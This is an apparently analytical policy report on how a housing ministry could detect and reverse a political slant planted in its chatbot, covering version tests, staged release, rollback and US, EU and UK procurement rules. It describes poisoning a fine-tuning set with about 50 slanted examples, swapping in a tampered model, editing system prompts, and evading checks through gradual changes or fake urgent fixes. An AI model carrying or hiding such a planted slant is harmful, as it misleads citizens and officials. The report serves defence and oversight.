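Before accepting the adapter, the ministry runs a version comparison. The ministry should use questions the contractor has never seen, because a contractor who knew them could train the adapter to answer only those fairly. It should also decide in advance which results would make it reject the adapter.

The stored answers from the old version need protection too. The Australian Cyber Security Centre points out that a comparison is invalid if someone has tampered with the reference data. An attacker who made the stored answers about the rent bill more one-sided could hide the same slant in the new version. Hashing the answers when the ministry collects them would prevent this.

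Test questions do not stay secret for long on a hosted service because they pass through the supplier's computers, so the ministry would need new ones for each test. Even then, the test would stop only attackers whose political slant the questions happen to cover.

### Staged release and rollback

A staged release gives the new version to a small share of users first. This works well for finding crashes and wrong answers about forms, but it is slow to reveal a slant on one bill. Suppose 100 people a day ask about the rent bill and a tenth of them get the new version. If the share of slanted answers has risen from 10 to 20 per cent, the ministry needs about 133 answers from the new version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. Collecting them takes about 13 days. The main benefit is that by then only about 130 people would have asked the new version about the bill, compared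 with 1,300 under a full release.

Speed is also an unreliable sign of an attack. The NSA guidance suggests that abrupt, dramatic changes are more likely to be attacks, and gradual ones ordinary drift. This may be true of attacks meant to break a system, but someone trying to influence policy has good reason to make changes gradually.

If the ministry finds a slant, it needs to return to the previous version quickly. It should save the adapter, system prompt, filters, search index and software together, because an old adapter may not work properly with a prompt written for the new one. Staff should also practise switching back. Rolling back helps no matter who the attacker was, as long as the saved version is clean. It doesn't correct briefings that officials have already written, so the ministry also needs records of which version produced each answer.

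Keeping old versions can conflict with the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which tells organisations to securely delete the relevant data and configuration when they decommission a model. The ministry should therefore class a saved version as a backup for as long as it needs that version for rollback or comparison.

Banerjee and Aarne also propose "AI control", which means monitoring and restricting a model on the assumption that it may be compromised. Most of their examples, such as isolating the model from other systems, are better suited to models that take actions than to models that write lopsided summaries. Their suggestion to buy from several suppliers is more useful here, because a second supplier's model could check whether each summary of the rent bill includes both of the ministry's estimates. This would help if one supplier were compromised,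 but less if both models had learned the same slant from the same web pages.

### System prompts and reference documents

An attacker who finds the adapter too well guarded can edit the system prompt instead. The prompt therefore needs the same two signatures, acceptance test and saved earlier versions as the adapter. These controls take little work because the prompt is short, and approvers can read every word of a proposed change. Approvers may still misjudge the effect of a change, as Grok's instruction to distrust the media showed.

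Banerjee and Aarne want standards to cover attestation, which would prove to users that they are talking to the stated model with the stated prompt. Voluntarily publishing prompts gives users weaker assurance, because the published version may be incomplete, as xAI's was.

Reference documents are harder to control because they change constantly. If two officials had to approve every edit to the ministry's website, a corrected deadline might appear too late. The ministry could require two approvals only for pages about bills before parliament, and automatically rerun the relevant test questions whenever one of those pages changes. It could publish urgent corrections at once and review them afterwards. Limiting retrieval to approved pages keeps out fake news sites, and version histories make it possible to spot a press officer's quiet edit, but neither measure helps if the minister openly approves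 a one-sided page.

### Requirements and advice

Most official guidance on these controls is voluntary. The UK government code uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but even the requirements apply only to organisations that choose to follow the code. A ministry that adapts a model counts as both a developer and an operator.

| Subject | What the UK code requires | What it only recommends |
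|---|---|---|
| Public training data | Documenting where it came from and how the developer used it | Recording the web address and date |
| Model files | Version control, and published hashes for parts that others receive | |
| System prompts | An audit trail that covers prompts | A log of changes |
| Testing | Tests before deployment, and fresh evaluations of released models | Independent security testers |
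| Updates | Telling users before an update | Early access for operators, and testing major updates as new models |
| Recovery | A tested recovery plan | The ability to restore a known good state |

The code does not require different people to write and approve a change, and it doesn't mention political slant. It recommends but does not require a log of prompt changes, although prompt changes caused the best-documented political incidents. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), a European standard, has the same 13 principles and is also voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it.

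American agencies must already apply general security controls from SP 800-53, a catalogue published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but the version for language models is unfinished. The page for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, updated on 20 October 2026, still lists assistants based on language models as a proposed use case and has draft controls only for predictive AI. The title follows an executive order telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". According to Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, a 2026 defence law directs the Pentagon to create a security framework for the AI it buys.

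Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to write voluntary standards with three levels of protection. The lowest would defend against about ten professionals with a budget of up to $1 million, and the highest against states that can deploy 1,000 people and nearly $1 billion. They also propose a centre for sharing information about attacks, new research programmes, and exercises in which government teams try to break into AI companies while private specialists try to poison models. These exercises could become mandatory for some federal suppliers in the third year. The proposals apply to companies that develop the most advanced models, so they would not cover a small firm that adapts a model for one ministry.

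### Hosted, downloaded and publicly built models

An agency can apply more or fewer of these controls depending on how it gets its model. It can rent a hosted commercial model, download one whose weights are public, or use one from a public institution. The best-known model from a public institution is Apertus, which the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025.

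| | Hosted commercial model | Downloaded open-weight model | Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Answers and the supplier's documents | Weights, but usually not the training data | Weights, training code and documented training data |
| Freeze | While the supplier offers that version | Indefinitely | Indefinitely |
| Reverse | To an older version, if the supplier still offers it | To any saved copy | To any saved copy, or a published checkpoint from during training |
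| Who could still tilt it | The supplier's staff and leaders, and states that can compel them | The original developer, and the agency's own staff and contractors | People who publish text online, the public developers, and the agency's own staff and contractors |

Suppliers of hosted models often let customers request a dated version, but the agency cannot hash the weights, so it has to trust that they have not changed. The best it can do is ask the model the same test questions every day and look for changes in its answers. The supplier may also add its own instructions or filters, and it will eventually retire the version.

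An agency that downloads a model can hash it to detect changes, keep using the same version and examine its activations. It also becomes responsible for securing the servers that run it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that model-sharing platforms still host files containing malicious code, and recommends file formats that cannot run code. Keeping the same version also preserves any slant that the developer gave the model.

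Apertus offers the most to inspect, but a ministry could not rebuild the model cheaply even with all its components. The larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Training it took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, or roughly six months on 1,000 powerful AI chips. A ministry could more realistically search the training data for material about rent control. Openness also lets attackers study the same data and filters, which is why Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping filters secret. Apertus is also less capable than the leading commercial models.

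### Freezing a version without delaying security fixes

A frozen version of a model may keep a flaw that the supplier has already fixed. The UK government code requires developers to provide security updates where possible and operators to pass them on. An agency that spent three months testing every update for political slant could leave its users exposed to a known attack.

The ministry can still make many fixes without changing the weights, such as patching the server software, blocking a malicious type of file or revoking a stolen password. It should therefore freeze the weights, prompt and software separately. Filters need more care, because a new filter can make the chatbot refuse political questions.

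Sometimes only new weights will fix the problem, for example when a certain wording makes the model reveal private data, and a short test is then better than none. Suppose the ministry has stored answers on its 20 most contested topics and collects 200 new answers on each, enough to detect a rise in slanted answers from 10 to 20 per cent on any one topic. If its servers can produce 50 answers at a time and each takes five seconds, all 4,000 will be ready in about seven minutes. Judging them would take longer, and there would probably be about one false alarm, but the ministry could still finish the same day. In the meantime, it could switch off the affected feature.

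An attacker could abuse this faster route by labelling a political change as an urgent fix, so emergency updates should still need two signatures and should expire after about a week unless the new version passes the full test. The ministry also needs a fallback if an update expires, because going back to the previous version would restore the security flaw. It could keep the affected feature switched off or use another supplier's model that it has already tested.

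With a hosted model, the ministry may not get to make this choice. A supplier can update its service for every customer at once. This is often good for security, but it also means the supplier can change political answers everywhere before any agency has tested them. The UK government code recommends that developers offer early access and versioned interfaces so that operators can evaluate changes first. If a supplier offers neither, an agency can test the new version only after the public has started using it.

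## What procurement rules require of suppliers

An agency can search a contractor's training examples, compare two versions of a model or go back to an old one only if its contract allows it. The US government has written rules about political slant in the language models it buys. It aimed them at suppliers who build in their own politics, not at attackers, but they also affect how much an agency would learn about a planted slant.

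### Two principles for federal purchases

President Trump's July 2025 executive order on "woke" AI set two principles for the models that federal agencies buy. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum that officials usually call M-26-04, told agencies how to write these principles into contracts. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending and management.

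The first principle, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

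A slanted answer about the rent bill could satisfy the first principle, since every sentence in it is accurate. The second fits better, but its ban on partisan judgments covers only those that developers introduce intentionally. If somebody else poisoned the training data, the supplier did not intend the slant, so the agency would have to rely on the broader demand for a neutral tool. The exception for judgments that users can readily see is sensible because it limits the ban to hidden slant, much as Kwon and colleagues' emphasis on disclosure would.

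M-26-04 applies to the language models that agencies buy, with some exceptions. It encourages agencies to apply the principles to national security systems, including those used for intelligence, but doesn't require it. Its requirements therefore don't cover some of the internal tools in which outsiders would find a slant hardest to notice. Agencies also don't have to apply the memorandum to models they get under a free open-source licence, although they should check these models before using them. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the office's director extends it.

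### What suppliers have to disclose

For every purchase, an agency must request four things:

- the supplier's acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

Suppliers can meet the requirement to take user reports of problematic answers with a general email inbox. Agencies also had until 11 March 2026 to set up their own process for staff to report these answers. User reports should work well for detecting crude changes, such as the one that made Grok repeatedly bring up South Africa. They would rarely reveal a change of emphasis, because each user sees only one or two answers.

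An agency can also ask for enhanced disclosures, which Vought notes may be necessary for models that serve the public. These include system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, the supplier's bias tests and their methods, any training done outside the United States, and any changes made to comply with another government's rules. If the supplier did not develop the model, the agency can also ask what the supplier added, such as fine-tuning, prompts or filters. How much a reseller can reveal about the underlying model depends on whether the developer cooperates.

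None of these items is the training data, so a contractor could truthfully disclose that it had fine-tuned a model on 20,000 housing enquiries without showing the agency any of them. Vought also advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, making suppliers disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights, which white-box audits need. Because this advice covers only disclosure, it still allows an auditor to examine the weights on the supplier's own computers.

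Agencies are supposed to identify the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, which supports terminating the contract if a supplier refuses to correct a violation. The agency has to find the slant first, and a supplier that agrees to fix it can usually expect to keep the contract.

### The Energy Department's clause

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter of instructions to its contracting officers, turns M-26-04 into contract language. Its clause covers framing in more detail than the memorandum does. By default, a model must not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint, or "intentionally embed partisan framing in generic informational queries". The tenant's question about the rent cap is such a query.

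The clause also requires the contractor to test for bias, using government-approved test suites and, where feasible, matched prompts from opposing sides. The contractor must test again every year, or as often as the government specifies. It must give written notice before material changes to the model's architecture, known training data sources, safety policies or content moderation if the changes are likely to affect neutrality. If the contractor has adapted another company's model, it must describe its fine-tuning on request and explain the likely effect on bias. All of these requirements also apply to subcontractors at every tier.

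If the department finds systematic bias, the contractor has to fix it at no extra cost. If the contractor doesn't fix it in the time allowed, the department can withhold payments, suspend the affected functions or end the contract.

These terms are useful, but the contractor runs the tests itself and has to show the department its methods and results only on request. A bias introduced a month after the yearly check could remain in use for eleven months, longer than many bills spend in parliament. The contractor must give advance notice, but no minimum number of days is set. The instructions also do not cover management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories.

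### Three versions of the GSA clause

The GSA's standard terms matter more widely because it buys for much of the federal government. In March 2026 it published a first draft of clause 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), which covered almost any purchase of AI. After strong objections from industry, the agency published a narrower draft on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) compares the two drafts. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare also analyse the June draft in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (2026), as does the law firm PilieroMazza.

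The GSA announced the final wording of its AI contract clause on 28 September, and the clause took effect on 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, explains that it is a "class deviation", a departure from the GSA's acquisition regulation that contracting officers can use before formal rulemaking. It remains policy until the GSA withdraws it or completes the rulemaking, which will include another round of public comment. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, describes who the clause covers. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, discusses the clause's terms on model changes from a buyer's point of view.

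| Subject | March draft | June draft | In force since 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for AI capabilities | Language models that process government data, except in common commercial products or for incidental use | Purchases where a language model is a material feature and handles government data, including document and productivity tools |
| Notice of changes | Within 7 days of identifying a change that materially increases bias; 30 days before adding or materially changing a provider | Notices of model changes kept | Within 7 days of identifying such a change |
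| Access to a replacement model before the old one goes | 30 days for major versions and 15 for minor ones, with reasonable effort | Same periods | Same periods, still with reasonable efforts |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Contractors must "maximize" use of models from US companies free of foreign control; incidental foreign components allowed | Contractors need not pass foreign-control terms down to fully open models or open-source components |
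| Documentation | On request, existing documents on the system's logic, bias tests and known political biases | No duty to disclose source code, weights or trade secrets | On request, documents and test methods tied to the neutrality principles |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow both principles, with diversity, equity and inclusion as the example of a dogma | Both principles, without that example | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity; the ban on building in partisan judgments is gone |

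The required notice of changes gives no advance warning, as Zava points out, because the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change. If the contractor never notices that its new adapter has biased the answers about rent, the seven days never start. When another company retires the underlying model, the contractor only has to pass on the news within five business days and make best efforts to provide the replacement once it is available.

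Access to the replacement model would allow a proper comparison of the two versions. Testing 100 topics takes about 325,000 answers across both versions. If the models write 50 answers at a time and each takes five seconds, they could finish in about nine hours, so even 15 days is enough if the questions and judges are ready. But the right applies only when a contractor discontinues or replaces a model. A new system prompt or filter leaves the same model in place, and a contractor could argue that a new adapter does too.

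The most useful term for detecting a planted slant is the government's right to run its own automated tests on the system as users receive it. These tests cover the prompt and filters as well as the weights, and they do not depend on the supplier's honesty. The contractor must make best efforts to provide the necessary tools.

Under another term, the contractor must permanently delete government data and custom work when a contract ends, including fine-tuned weights, search indexes and backups, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. This protects confidential information but could also destroy evidence. If somebody discovered a year later that the ministry's briefings on the rent bill had been one-sided, the adapter that produced them might no longer exist.

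### Testing the rules on three cases

Suppose the housing ministry, though not an American agency, bought its chatbot under these rules. The table compares what the rules would reveal in three situations.

| Rule | Poisoned dataset at a subcontractor | Compromised supplier | Slant that the government wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-26-04, minimum | A general description of the base model | The same description, perhaps out of date | Nothing about the agency's own instructions |
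| M-26-04, enhanced | That the seller fine-tuned the model, but not on which examples | Prompts and test results, if the supplier reports them honestly | The supplier's prompts, but only to the agency |
| Energy Department clause | A description of the fine-tuning, and bias if the tests cover the topic | Bias, if the contractor tests honestly and covers the topic | Little, since the department approves the tests |
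| GSA clause in force | A shift, if the agency tests that topic | A shift, if the agency tests that topic | Whatever the agency chooses to look for |

In the first case, the contractor hires a labelling firm to write 2,000 answers about rent, and an employee there slants 50 of them. The GSA clause defines a subcontractor as a firm that handles government data. The labelling firm could write every answer from public sources, so the clause may not cover it unless the answers themselves count as government data. The clause is even less likely to cover the publisher of a free public dataset.

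The GSA narrowed the definition after companies complained that the June draft was too broad. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews, whom Will quotes, argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". That rule works well for protecting confidential records, because a firm that never sees them cannot leak them, but poorly for preventing poisoning, because someone who writes the training examples can bias the model without seeing those records. The Energy Department's approach of passing obligations down to every tier of supplier would work better against poisoning.

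The second case is an employee who swaps the supplier's approved model for a slanted copy, or a state that orders the supplier to do so. Most of the disclosures come from the supplier, so they would describe the approved model rather than the copy. In June, the GSA requested comments on a similar problem. According to Crowell & Moring, it asked whether the draft adequately addressed foreign ownership or control where changes to a model "could covertly affect Government Data, outputs, or decisions" without a change of contractor. The question covered only foreign control, although a domestic executive could make the same change. Frequent government tests are the best protection in the final clause, but the clause does not require agencies to run them.

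In the third case, the housing minister wants the chatbot to play down the lost homes. American rules would help least here because they mostly cover what suppliers owe the agency. If the agency's staff add a line to the system prompt, no supplier has to disclose it, and none of these rules requires the agency to publish it. M-26-04 expects agencies that build their own models to document how they trained and tested them, but not to publish that documentation. A supplier can at least cite the neutrality principle if an official asks it to favour a party.

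### Who decides what is neutral

A good argument for neutrality rules is that a ministry that unknowingly buys a partisan model spends public money on political advocacy and publishes it under its own name. Without a neutrality term in the contract, an agency that found such a slant might have no contractual grounds to demand a correction, especially if every sentence was accurate. The two principles, as worded in M-26-04, would also restrain suppliers of any political leaning.

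Even critics such as Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accept part of this argument. She said that "we very much do want to evaluate them for bias" (Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*). But she objected to the government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", a term that could mean different things to different people. An official could decide that a subject was ideological and refuse to work with a supplier whose model discussed it.

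That fear was easy to understand because diversity, equity and inclusion was the only "dogma" the March draft named. The final clause drops the example and most references to the "unbiased AI principles". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another digital rights group, told FedScoop that the shorter text left less opportunity for political abuse, but that an official could still use it to "attempt to force the hand of a vendor". The final clause lets the government suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had dealt with the problem.

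A minister who supports the rent cap could use this power without ordering a false statement. Suppose the minister thinks the estimate of lost homes is landlords' propaganda. The ministry could design its tests to mark any answer that leads with the estimate as ideological, and a supplier that wanted to keep the contract might train the model to put the estimate last. The supplier would then record the new slant as a correction of bias.

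The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, objected in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that firms that only integrate or use a model cannot guarantee its neutrality. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, said the GSA's changes reflected how technically and contractually unworkable the requirement was. The technical evidence partly supports both views, because nobody can certify that a model is neutral on every subject.

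The GSA's removal of the ban on building partisan judgments into models gives officials less to abuse, but it also removes agencies' clearest contractual grounds for objecting to a supplier that deliberately biases a model. M-26-04 still tells agencies to put both principles into their contracts, so they may have to add the neutrality terms that the GSA left out.

Part of the dispute would disappear if contracts also prohibited undisclosed changes, because comparing versions of a model can reveal a political shift without a definition of neutrality. The supplier would then have to explain the shift. This would make it harder for officials to get a slanted model secretly, though they could still demand one openly.

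### Rules based on a supplier's country

A simpler approach is to restrict models by origin. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' growing use of Chinese models with downloadable weights. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs called this growing use a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives.

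Some evidence supports treating a model's origin as a warning sign. Waight and colleagues found DeepSeek-R1's answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on nearly every question they asked, and researchers have found an internal feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in one of Alibaba's models. Both findings concern broad slants on subjects that matter to Beijing. They are a good reason not to use an untested Chinese model to brief diplomats, but they give little evidence of how it would describe a rent cap.

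A model's country of origin is also a poor guide to who can change it later. The developer of a Chinese model cannot alter a copy that an agency has already downloaded, while an American company can change a hosted model overnight. A ban on Chinese models would not stop a domestic contractor from adding 50 poisoned examples, or remove Chinese state media from American companies' training data.

The GSA ran into some of these difficulties between March and October. Its March ban on foreign components could have excluded Apertus, the Swiss public model, even though outsiders can inspect it far more thoroughly than most American models. In its June draft, the GSA instead considered who controlled the developer and whether a foreign government could compel that developer. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed risk-based screening but said the duties that the draft would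 have passed down to developers of open-weight models were unworkable.

Under the final clause, contractors need not pass down the foreign-control terms for a "fully open" model, whose architecture, weights, code and datasets anyone can inspect, but open-weight models get no such exception. The distinction is reasonable, because an auditor can search a fully open model's data for poison. However, searching 15 trillion tokens is a huge task, and the exception does not require anyone to have done it.

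### The Anthropic ruling

In the September 2026 appeals ruling on Anthropic, the judges accepted that even an American supplier's ability to influence its own model can be a security risk. Their concern has a technical basis, because whoever hosts a model can change it.

But the same is true of every company that hosts a model for the government. If the ability alone is a risk, replacing one supplier with another does not remove the risk. Dated versions, independent tests and a second supplier would reduce it, whichever company hosts the model.

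The background to the case also shows how a government could use a security rule against a supplier it disagrees with. Anthropic had sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that in August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

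The GSA's March draft would have dealt with such disagreements by contract. It gave the government a licence to use a model for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the model from refusing requests on the basis of the supplier's discretionary policies. The June draft limited the licence to the purposes of each contract. A government that wants protection from slant has some reason to preserve a supplier's freedom to refuse, because that freedom can block a minister's order for propaganda, although it can also obstruct a legitimate order.

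### The EU and the UK

The EU has no equivalent of the American neutrality principles, but its AI Act regulates suppliers directly, whether their customers are public or private. Companies that provide general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, give regulators technical documentation on request, and give information about their models to firms that build on them. The Act also calls for measures against data poisoning and model poisoning, where appropriate, in systems it classes as high-risk.

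The ministry's chatbot would probably fall outside the high-risk class, which includes systems that help decide who receives public benefits and systems intended to influence how people vote. The supplier sells the chatbot to explain housing policy, so it has neither purpose, and an attacker's hidden purpose does not change the classification.

The fine-tuning contractor would probably escape the rules on general-purpose models too. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies such a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computation used to train the original. For the larger Apertus model, that threshold is roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning it with three passes over 20,000 examples of 500 tokens each takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, some 160,000 times less than the threshold. The threshold may suit risks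 that come from a model's general capabilities, but giving a model a political slant takes very little computation.

European public buyers can fill some of these gaps with voluntary model contract clauses for AI, updated in 2025, which cover data, documentation and audits. The Commission has also proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act. According to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*, it would set "sovereignty" requirements for the cloud providers that public bodies can use. Like the American rules on foreign AI, these requirements would reduce one route of influence but would not require testing a model's answers.

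In the UK, the main duty falls on the public body. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions about them. When the government itself wants the model to be politically slanted, these records are more useful than the American disclosures because journalists and opposition parties can read them. But they describe each tool in general terms and would not reveal a sentence added to the prompt.

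British buyers can exclude a supplier on national security grounds under the Procurement Act 2023, and official guidance includes questions they can ask bidders about their use of AI. The requirements in the UK government's voluntary code on AI security are more relevant, and a ministry could make them binding by writing them into its contract.

### Terms that the evidence supports

To protect itself against a political slant planted in a model, a ministry would need several contract terms that the American, European and British rules mostly omit. It would get them more easily by bargaining jointly with other agencies, because a supplier that offers its models for $0.47 per agency has little reason to negotiate with each one.

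The first requirement is that suppliers provide a complete copy of the fine-tuning data, with a record of who wrote each example. The copy must be complete because about 50 examples may be enough to tilt a model's answers on one subject, and a summary of the dataset would not reveal them. The requirement should cover every firm that writes or selects examples, whether or not it handles government data.

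Suppliers should give **notice before every change**, including changes to adapters, system prompts and filters as well as new models. Changes to Grok's prompt shifted its answers on many political subjects without a new model, so a rule that requires notice only when a supplier replaces a model is too narrow. The ministry might require 15 days in which it can use both versions, with a temporary exception for urgent security fixes.

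The contract should also require acceptance tests on named policies, with limits the ministry sets in advance. For example, the ministry could reject an update if the share of one-sided answers about any bill on its list rose by more than five percentage points without a good explanation. An update could probably meet a requirement for a good overall score despite such a rise on a single bill.

**An independent auditor** could examine the weights and training data on the supplier's premises, so the supplier wouldn't have to hand either over. This would be consistent with M-26-04's advice. White-box tools, which need the weights, have had mixed results, so if a supplier will grant access to only one of these, the ministry should ask for the training data.

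To preserve evidence, contracts should also require the supplier to keep each model version for an agreed period and log which one produced each answer. The ministry would copy any custom adapter before the supplier deleted it. These records may contain private conversations, so the ministry would need to restrict who could read them.

Finally, the contract should bind the ministry too. Every instruction officials give the supplier about political content would go to the national audit office, along with the test questions and the thresholds for passing. The supplier could report a request to favour a party without risking its contract. Without these terms, better data access and stricter tests would mostly give whichever minister was in office more control over the model.
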